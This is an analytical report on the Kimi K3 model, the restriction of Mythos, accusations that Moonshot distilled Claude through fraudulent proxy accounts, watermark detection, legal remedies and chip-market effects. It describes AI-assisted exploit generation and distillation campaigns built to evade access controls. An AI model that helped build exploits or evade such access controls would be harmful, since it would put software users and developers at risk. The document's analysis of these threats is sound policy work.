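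These results show that Huang's remark that open models were "available anyhow" was premature in July. In their joint government evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI asked K3 to build exploits for 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best publicly released closed models did so in six or seven. Withholding Mythos therefore still kept an important capability from attackers who could only download models.

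Uren (2026) nevertheless argued in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate over Mythos moot. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned organisations to prepare. By autumn, Uren and Huang had a much stronger case. On June 2, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 less than three months later, and by the end of September Anthropic's researchers had written that such models had arrived.

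The head start was useful while it lasted, because a fix to Firefox or wolfSSL protects users who have never heard of Mythos. It helped less with software that only one hospital or factory uses, which the partners would have had no reason to examine. Those organisations need their own model, or a supplier who has one.

A fix also protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. As AI finds more flaws and developers publish more fixes, attackers will have more chances to do this unless updates reach users faster.

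Restricting a model as far ahead as Mythos was in April seems justified for some months, provided that defenders use the time to install patches and that access widens steadily. The same reasoning does not support a ban on Chinese models. Anthropic could keep Mythos from attackers because it held the only copies, whereas the weights of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro are already on computers around the world. A criminal abroad could keep using them after a ban, while an American security team that obeyed it would have to make do with Ergo or hope that a closed model did not refuse the work.

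## The charge that Moonshot copied Claude

When Bessent threatened sanctions in July, he cited theft, not backdoors or hacking. The charge is that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers it obtained by deception from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which includes Fable and Mythos. The published evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers in bulk is fairly good, though it comes from a competitor. The evidence that much of K3's ability comes from Fable is weak.

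### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It writes many varied prompts for the task, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher), and stores each answer with its prompt. It then discards the bad answers, which is easy with code because a program can run it and test whether it works. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the remaining pairs.

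During fine-tuning, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. If p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token the teacher actually wrote, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to the last token T, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with only 0.1 if the probability was 90%. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for new but similar prompts.

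SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) describes a richer form of distillation, in which the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to all possible next words, such as 90% for one and 8% for another. Developers can do this with their own models, but customers of a closed model normally receive only the finished text, so the student learns less from each answer.

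A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of these tasks. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as the reward.

The student can learn how the teacher breaks down problems, when it uses tools and how it checks its work. It does not receive the teacher's weights, design or training data, and it probably gains little on subjects the prompts didn't cover. It may copy the teacher's mistakes, and Anthropic warns that the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

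Distillation also cannot replace the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its earlier K2 model on 15.5 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. But at Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers would cost only $340,000.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and rely more on reinforcement learning. SiliconANGLE quoted him arguing that if fine-tuning on another model's answers were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers. This is a good argument that distillation isn't the whole explanation, but a weaker one that it doesn't help, especially since a teacher model can also supply tasks and grades for reinforcement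 learning.

### Permission and deception

American developers also use distillation openly. OpenAI sells it as a product feature, according to the newsletter essay *The Model That Rattled Wall Street*. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, which came out the day before K3, Fortune (2026) reported. Critics say this is exactly the kind of distillation Washington has threatened to punish, according to Asia Times. But Thinking Machines disclosed its use of K2.5, and it did not need false accounts because Moonshot publishes the model's weights.

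Kratsios objected to distillation that was "large-scale" and "covert". Axios interpreted the administration's position to be that small-scale or authorised distillation is a normal part of AI development, but industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, evasive access or broken terms is theft.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs got around this by buying from proxy services that resell access through networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

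A single prompt rarely identifies a distiller. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

### The evidence against Moonshot

American companies had complained about distillation long before K3. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people apparently connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American labs, Computer Weekly reported. Google described one campaign that sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation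 attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic published the most detailed case against Moonshot on February 23. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts and focused on coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer.

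Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot by matching metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic could observe this traffic directly, and its allegation is specific. But it competes with Moonshot and campaigns for tighter chip controls on China, and outsiders cannot check the match without the underlying records. The exchanges support the claim that Moonshot learned from Claude, possibly for K3, but they cannot show that it distilled Fable, because they took place before Fable's release in June.

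Kratsios made that more specific claim on July 22, when he wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform to switch quickly between access methods and avoid detection. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, he had already accused China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" against American models. The detail about the platform suggests that the government knew something about Moonshot's internal systems, but Kratsios did not publish the information. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers soon pointed to the lack of evidence.

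The timing casts doubt on the charge. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since July 1 and that Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. According to SiliconANGLE, he thought two weeks was too short for Moonshot to collect enough answers, train on them and publish the result. Fable's brief release in June, before the government blocked it, might have given Moonshot a little longer. A few weeks is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be enough to collect some of Fable's answers and add a last round of fine-tuning, so a limited version of the charge could still be true.

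Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". The reply that SiliconANGLE quoted contained no figures for Fable. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Bloomberg the same day that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts that tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Those requests amount to less than 0.5% of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, though hidden reasoning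 may be more valuable than ordinary answers. OpenAI disrupted the campaign in July. If the campaign also began that month, it came too late to explain much of K3.

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a broader warning that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. China's government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The number of tokens alone doesn't establish that, because billions of tokens could make up much of a model's fine-tuning data but only a tiny fraction of all the text it learned from.

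Better evidence that distillation matters came in late November, after American companies had strengthened their defences. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. If losing access to American models delayed GLM-5.5, those models' answers must have been useful to Zhipu. But this is one unnamed person's account of a company other than Moonshot, and Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

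### What "watermarks" could mean

Bessent did not explain in his published remarks what the "watermarks" on Chinese models were, and the strength of his evidence depends on what they were.

Strictly speaking, a text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately adds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one method in 2023. Before the model generates each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above that and would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts.

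A student model can pick up this pattern from its teacher. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could detect training on watermarked answers even when these made up only 5% of the training text. If Bessent meant a watermark of this kind, the developer with the key could test K3's published weights and report the result. No such test appears to be public. A positive result would need careful interpretation, because people post AI-written text online and a developer might collect some of it by accident, though a strong pattern would be much harder to explain that way.

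A developer could also give suspected distillers slightly unusual answers to rare questions, then check whether another company's model repeats them. Repeated answers would be good evidence of distillation if they had never appeared anywhere else.

Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model that calls itself Claude or uses phrases typical of Claude. This is weak evidence of copying because people post many of Claude's conversations, answers and code online. A model trained on this material can learn that AI assistants often introduce themselves as Claude. The harness can also cause a model to misidentify itself. Anthropic's Claude Code, which also works with K3, has used instructions that tell the model it is Claude Code.

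Anthropic's access records are much better evidence of secret collection than what K3 calls itself. If 60% of models trained on secretly collected Claude answers sometimes called themselves Claude, and 40% of models trained only on the public web did too, someone who thought secret collection was 50% likely should raise that to only 60% after seeing a model use the name. A model that never uses the name may still have been trained on Claude's answers, because a careful distiller would delete the name before training.

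### The replies from China

Moonshot had not commented when SiliconANGLE reported Kratsios's charge, but the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "entirely unfounded". On July 27 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that American officials had ignored how little time separated the Chinese and American releases. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

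Inkling partly supports the last point, because Thinking Machines did train on a Chinese model's answers. But that does not rebut Anthropic's complaint about false accounts, which the ministry's statement never mentions. After the September advisory, the ministry again said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

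### Which laws Moonshot might have broken

Huang made a similar point about distillation when he told Axios that learning from AI and other sources is "fundamental to intelligence". That is a reasonable description of the technique, but it does not settle whether a company may lie to get access to the model it learns from. Huang addressed that separately, accepting that companies could be penalized for breaches of contract or privacy, and Anthropic's complaint is mainly about such deception. It is harder to determine which law would apply and how anyone would enforce it.

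Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, so a breach of contract would be fairly easy to show if Moonshot had opened the accounts itself. If a proxy service opened them, Moonshot could say that it never agreed to the terms. Anthropic would then have to show that the proxy acted on Moonshot's behalf, or that Moonshot knowingly caused the breach. It would also have to prove how much money it lost, which could be hard because somebody presumably paid for many of the answers. Copyright law could also block the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that copied public posts, partly because X was using its terms to restrict copying that copyright law gave it no right to restrict. Anthropic could reply that Claude's answers are not public posts and that the distillers used false identities.

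The privacy part of Huang's exception fits the charge less well, because a distiller normally wants the model's answers rather than facts about its users. The proxy services do raise a privacy concern, since requests from customers who aren't involved in distillation pass through the same networks.

To win a trade secret claim, Anthropic would have to show that the information is valuable because it is secret and that it took reasonable steps to protect it. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public, so a single answer is hardly a secret, but a very large collection might be. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a company might have misappropriated a trade secret by using a bot to copy more than 43 million insurance quotes from a rival's website, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate because developers deliberately conceal it. American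 law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the false accounts would help Anthropic's case. Just Security nonetheless considers it a new and unsettled question whether model outputs collected this way qualify as trade secrets.

Copyright looks like the weakest claim. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, so many of Claude's answers may have no copyright, and Anthropic's terms transfer any rights in an answer to the customer. Moonshot could also defend itself by citing a 2025 ruling, won by Anthropic, that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use. The judge did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books.

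Critics make a moral version of the same point. They say Anthropic and its American rivals trained on web material without asking most of its authors, and now object when others train on their models' answers. Just Security replies that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the Chinese labs deliberately got around access controls. That reply is sound about the false accounts, but it doesn't strengthen Anthropic's claim to own what Claude writes.

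Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. Just Security thinks it may fit the case more directly than trade-secret law because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. But an indictment would be hard to enforce against people who stay in China.

A civil judgment would also be hard to enforce. The United States and China have no treaty for enforcing each other's court judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced American ones only occasionally. But Moonshot has been entitled to a share of Amazon's revenue from K3 since September, and a court might order Amazon to pay that money to a successful plaintiff instead. Moonshot could lose more in an American court as its business with American hosts grows.

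### Sanctions and American users

The difficulty of enforcement is the best argument for sanctions. "Punish the misconduct" is of little use to Anthropic if nobody can collect the penalty, and a lab that expects no penalty has little reason to stop. The Treasury could act without waiting for Moonshot to appear in court. But that also means it could punish the company without testing the evidence in public, which matters because the government has not released its evidence about Fable.

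The strongest reply is that sanctions would also burden American users, who did nothing wrong. A company that downloaded K3 opened no false accounts and had no way of knowing how Moonshot trained the model. Stopping that company from using K3 would return nothing to Anthropic, which still has Claude's weights and can still sell Claude.

American law does sometimes burden innocent buyers. The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft happened abroad. In 2011 an appeals court upheld its power to keep out Chinese railway wheels made with an American company's secret process, regardless of what the American buyers knew. But that procedure requires evidence and a hearing, and it probably doesn't cover K3, because the same court ruled in 2015 that the commission's powers apply to physical goods and not to data sent over the internet.

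The intermediate step in the Just Security plan is to sanction the proxy services or individual engineers who ran the collection. This would be closer to what Huang asked for, and neither penalty would prevent an American company from running K3 or paying Moonshot for it. The plan pairs each step with clear conditions for lifting the pressure, such as dismantling the false accounts. New proxies would probably appear, so American companies would still need technical defences.

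## DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the claim that US companies will not be driven out

Whether or not Moonshot copied Claude, it sells a model that comes close to Fable for less than a third of the price. Huang told Axios that cheap open models would raise demand for chips, and that there was "zero possibility" of China driving out US companies. These claims need separate tests because chipmakers such as Nvidia can gain from more computing whatever model people run, while model developers such as Anthropic gain only when people pay for their models.

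### The share falls of January 2025 and July 2026

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). DeepSeek had released a model that seemed to rival leading American ones at a much lower cost, and investors feared that the world would need fewer chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell more than 19%, and US-listed shares of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15%.

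Nvidia responded by calling DeepSeek's work "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling". Test-time scaling improves a model's answers by having it do more computing while it answers, usually by writing out long reasoning first. A model that was cheap to train can therefore still need many chips once people start using it.

Nvidia's shares fell less in July 2026, and K3 was only one cause of the decline. The main index of American chip shares lost about 10% in the week of K3's release, as Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf reported in *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*. But on Friday, July 17, the day after the release, the index fell only 1.6% and Nvidia fell 2.2%. The decline had begun weeks earlier. A fund that holds 30 chip stocks had lost 20% since its peak on June 22, according to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026). Over that period, Intel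 fell about 33% and Nvidia only about 3%.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Chip shares had risen steeply, many traders had bought them with borrowed money, and Bloomberg had reported that Google was months late with its next flagship model. One fund manager told Cherian and colleagues that people were simply taking profits in stocks that had "gone crazy". OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026) describes K3 as a further shock to already unsettled markets. Huang's complaint that Wall Street had "misunderstood the impact of Kimi" can therefore apply to only part of the fall.

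Some investors were already treating chips and models separately, as Huang does in his two claims. An analyst at the trading company IG said that K3 had cut $314 billion from the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). The following Monday, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4% because traders expected more competition between AI developers to increase infrastructure spending.

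### Nvidia's sales after each shock

Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, nine months after the DeepSeek fall. That was up 62% from a year earlier, which implies about $35 billion in the same quarter of 2024. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, the first full one after K3's release, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, more than three times the figure two years earlier.

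The large cloud companies that buy many of these chips also greatly increased their spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $44.9 billion on capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). It had spent about $14 billion in the last quarter of 2024, just before the DeepSeek fall.

Chip sales kept growing after DeepSeek's release, despite some investors' expectation that it would cause a collapse. But sales were already rising fast, so DeepSeek did not necessarily cause the growth. Nvidia's revenue grew by 94% in the year to October 2024, faster than in the year after the release. Companies were also already planning to spend much more. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, a few days before Nvidia's shares fell.

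To measure DeepSeek's effect on chip sales, we would need to know how many chips companies would have bought if DeepSeek had never released its model. Models improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026, and companies began to use them as agents that work for hours at a time. Those changes could have raised sales without DeepSeek, and sales might have been higher without it.

Huang said cheap AI would raise demand for chips by bringing in more users. DeepSeek may also have raised demand by making American developers fear that it would catch up, which would have led them to buy more chips. American technology shares recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced large investments, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article.

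The figures around K3's release are no more conclusive. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 26, up 18% from the previous quarter. Almost all of that quarter came before K3's release. In the next quarter, revenue grew 20%. K3 did not stop companies from buying chips, but such a small change in the growth rate is poor evidence that it made them buy more.

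Companies also order chips long before they receive them. According to 林's summary of the interview, Huang said that shortages of chip production, memory, electricity and land were slowing construction and delaying any glut. While buyers are waiting for chips, Nvidia's sales depend mainly on how many it can supply, so a fall in demand might at first shorten the queue without reducing sales.

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. That would be a 12% rise, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The forecast includes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, and it may be too low.

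secwatch.observer also divides data-centre sales by customer. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion worth in the quarter to October. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion worth, almost three times as much as a year earlier. This fits Huang's prediction that AI would spread to more industries, although some of the smaller clouds rent their chips to the big American developers.

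Alphabet's capital expenditure exceeded the $39.1 billion in cash its operations generated, and Axios reported that this had made investors nervous. A company can spend more than it earns only while shareholders and lenders expect a good return. If cheap models reduce that return, cloud companies could order fewer chips even while people use more AI.

### What happens when a customer switches

In July 2026, Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and K3 cost $15, so a customer who switched to K3 would have to use 3.3 times as many tokens to spend as much as before. The company in the earlier example, which paid $5,000 a month for 100 million Fable tokens, would have to generate 333 million K3 tokens a month.

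Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, then

new use = old use × (old price / new price)^e

With an elasticity of 1, use rises to 3.3 times its earlier level and spending stays the same. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities "just above one" from data on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure. At 1.1, the company would use 376 million tokens and spend $5,640, or 13% more than before.

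Huang's argument resembles the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's total use of coal. Demirer and colleagues concluded that there was "limited scope" for such an effect, but they call their estimate preliminary, and it covers only the short run. Companies may need many months to redesign their products around cheaper AI, so the long-run response could be larger. But some of the extra use of a cheaper model may come from customers switching from rivals, which doesn't increase total use.

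*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that overall demand was inelastic, meaning its elasticity was below 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, the company would use 183 million K3 tokens and spend about $2,740, a little over half its old bill. The study also found some evidence of a Jevons effect for cheap, fast models, which customers put to so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply. Huang's prediction may therefore hold for some kinds of work but not others.

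Demand for chips depends on the number of tokens times the computing each one needs. Anthropic does not publish Fable's computing per token. If K3 needs as much as Fable, Moonshot's low price comes from lower margins or cheaper inputs, and any increase in use requires more chips. If K3 needs 30% as much, its efficiency could account for the whole difference in price, and use would have to grow to 3.3 times its previous level to keep the same number of chips busy.

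The real figure may lie between the two. Analysts cited by InternetUA say Chinese developers usually design their models to need less computing, partly because of American export controls. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a K3 token needs half the computing of a Fable token and the customer starts with 100 million Fable tokens a month.

| K3 output tokens a month | Customer pays | Computing compared with before |
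|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1,500 | 0.5 times |
| 200 million | $3,000 | The same |
| 333 million | $5,000 | 1.7 times |
| 500 million | $7,500 | 2.5 times |

If the customer buys between 200 and 333 million tokens, chipmakers gain, but the companies that sell models take in less money than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the customer would buy slightly fewer than 200 million, and chipmakers would lose too.

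K3's first days support the first step of Huang's reasoning, that a good, cheap model attracts heavy use. Moonshot wrote that within 48 hours demand had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity", as quoted in *Chinese Startup Moonshot's Kimi K3 AI Model Halts New Subscription* (2026). Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connected the resulting pause in new subscriptions with China's difficulty getting AI chips, so the pause also suggests limited supply.

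More demand for chips does not always mean more demand for Nvidia's. An American host that runs K3 on Nvidia servers may buy more of them, but a host in China may use Chinese chips. American developers are also important buyers of chips for training, and if K3 takes enough of their revenue, they may have to buy fewer. That would offset some of Nvidia's gain from wider use of K3.

### American companies that use Chinese models

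Like Cursor, DoorDash uses Chinese models to save money. InternetUA reports that it gives the hardest tasks to Anthropic's models and the lighter ones to Moonshot's. Such a customer still needs Claude, but Anthropic loses the routine work, which may account for most of the tokens.

Microsoft would be a more important case because it is a large investor in OpenAI. In 林's transcript, Allen mentions reports that Microsoft was testing and using Kimi, and that Chinese models might replace some of the OpenAI and Anthropic services it uses internally. Huang did not discuss Microsoft in his reply. Testing Kimi does not mean Microsoft has decided to switch, but even a partial replacement would suggest that a big price difference matters much more than loyalty.

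These examples show that American companies do switch, but not how much of the market has switched. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for an average of 80% of monthly tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost six times as much as open ones. At those averages, about 96% of customers' spending went to closed models (80 × 6 = 480, compared with 20 × 1 = 20 for open models).

A National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Demirer and colleagues, quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, put open models' share of tokens at "consistently below 30%". That figure includes open models from every country, so the Chinese models' share was smaller. Demirer and colleagues thought that closed models must have attractions that standard measures of intelligence miss.

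Both studies appeared before K3, a much better open model than any available in 2025. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the total market. Its customers are mostly developers who can change models easily, and large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI may be slower to move. OpenRouter's figures may also understate the use of open models, because they leave out companies that run Qwen or K3 on their own servers.

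### Whether free models lead users to paid ones

If Huang is right that people who try free models often go on to pay for better ones, K3 could bring OpenAI and Anthropic more customers than it takes away.

The best evidence in his favour is that business customers have tended to buy better models as prices fell. The average price they paid stayed fairly flat, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a talk by Fradkin. A later paper of the same title, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, found that the price of a given level of intelligence had nonetheless fallen about a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

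Customers could have bought the same quality for less money, but many used the savings to move to better models. The token-weighted intelligence score of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a passage from the later paper that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. This doesn't establish that customers moved from open models to closed ones, because replacing an open model with a better open one would also have raised the score.

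In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined new model releases on OpenRouter and found that some mainly attracted new users while others mainly took demand from competitors. Many applications used several models at once. Huang's account could therefore be right about some models and his critics' fear about others. The study dates from April 2025, so it doesn't show which kind of release K3 was.

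None of these studies follows people who started with a free open model to see whether they later paid for Claude or ChatGPT. OpenRouter's customers are a poor group for this test because most of them already pay for AI. The known cases at Cursor and DoorDash show the opposite: experienced customers of American services moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese models.

Huang also overlooks the free versions of closed services. Someone curious about AI can use ChatGPT in a browser for free, whereas running K3 takes a large server. An ordinary person is far more likely to first try AI through OpenAI than through a downloaded model, and OpenAI can then sell that person a subscription directly.

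Some companies do begin by running an open model themselves and find it too much trouble. Huang expects them to move to a closed service, but they could instead pay a host such as Fireworks or Amazon to run the same model. Because hosts are convenient too, Anthropic or OpenAI will win these customers only if their models are also better or more trusted.

*State of AI* reports heavy use of expensive models and concludes that customers will pay more for a model that is clearly better or more trustworthy. American developers can keep those customers as long as they stay ahead. But downloadable models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so customers can soon get something similar to each new closed model for much less.

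### Anthropic's flotation and OpenAI's growth

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, four months after K3's release. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but by December 4 they were about 45% above that price. Investors who bought at these prices knew about K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, and evidently did not expect Chinese competition to ruin Anthropic. But investors' expectations can be wrong, as they were when investors in the same market sold Nvidia shares in January 2025.

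OpenAI's position looked less secure. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), published by Fortune in December, suggests that the company's growth was no longer speeding up. Sales can still rise every month when the growth rate is stagnant, so the article does not show that OpenAI's sales were shrinking. Moonshot is not the obvious cause either, because OpenAI's customers could also have moved to Anthropic or Google. Separating these causes would require knowing where the departing customers went.

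### Bankruptcy, lost share and lower margins

Huang's phrase about running companies "off the road" could mean, at worst, that American developers go bankrupt or stop making leading models. It could also mean that they survive with a smaller market share, or keep their customers only by accepting a lower profit on each sale.

"Zero possibility" is most plausible if it means that China will not bankrupt the whole American industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses besides selling their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to K3. Anthropic has just found buyers for $81 billion of its shares. The industry would collapse only if most of these companies failed at once, which is extremely unlikely in the next few years.

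The claim is much weaker for any one company. A start-up whose only product is a mid-priced model could lose its business when customers can download a better one. Even a leading developer could get into financial trouble if it had promised to buy more computing than its revenue could pay for. Chinese competition could contribute to such a failure without being the only cause.

American developers have already lost some market share, since DoorDash gives Moonshot work that an American model could do. Whether that hurts them depends on how fast the market grows. If the market doubles while their share falls from 80% to 60%, their revenue still rises by half. Huang's expectation of rapid growth is therefore a good reason to think they can prosper while losing share, but not to think they will keep their share.

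US companies' profit margins could shrink even if no customer leaves. Suppose Anthropic spends $20 (an invented figure) to produce a million Fable tokens. If it sells them for $50, it makes $30. If competition from K3 forces it to cut the price to $25, it makes $5 and has to sell six times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Developers use these profits to help pay for training their next models, so a long price war could slow that work without bankrupting them.

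Competition has increased. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with technology driving the decline until May 2024 and competition driving it afterwards. It measures market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly like going from two equal-sized companies to five.

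Margins can hold up as prices fall, because the cost of producing a token has dropped too, and many customers have moved to better models at higher prices. American developers can protect their margins while they have better models to sell. If a Chinese company repeatedly released weights as good as the best closed model on the day that model came out, the American developers would struggle to recover the cost of training. Chinese competition could then drive some of them out of the market, and nothing Huang said rules that out.

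In the longer transcript, Huang made a more careful prediction that closed models would continue to prosper for many years. The evidence up to December 2026 supports this prediction much better than it supports "zero".

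## Commercial interests on both sides and Huang's later campaign

Nvidia profits if customers and politicians believe Huang's forecasts about chips and competition. Anthropic and OpenAI, which warned Washington about Chinese models, compete with those models for customers. Both sides also gave reasons unrelated to profit. Within three days of the Axios interview, Huang was publicly making his case to the government.

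### What Nvidia could gain or lose

Nvidia can gain whichever developer wins. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) says that for sellers of "picks and shovels", "the more models the merrier".

Open weights may also give Nvidia a wider range of customers. A closed model runs only where its developer allows, and some of the largest companies in that business, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips. Anyone can host an open-weight model, including hospital groups and small cloud companies that don't design chips. More customers like these would make Nvidia less dependent on a few very large buyers.

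Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favor a ban on Chinese models. It makes open-weight models called Nemotron, and a ban would remove some of their strongest competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* puts the largest Nemotron model, released in June 2026, at 550 billion parameters, about a fifth of K3's size. But Nvidia gives Nemotron away and earns its money from hardware, so this is probably a minor consideration.

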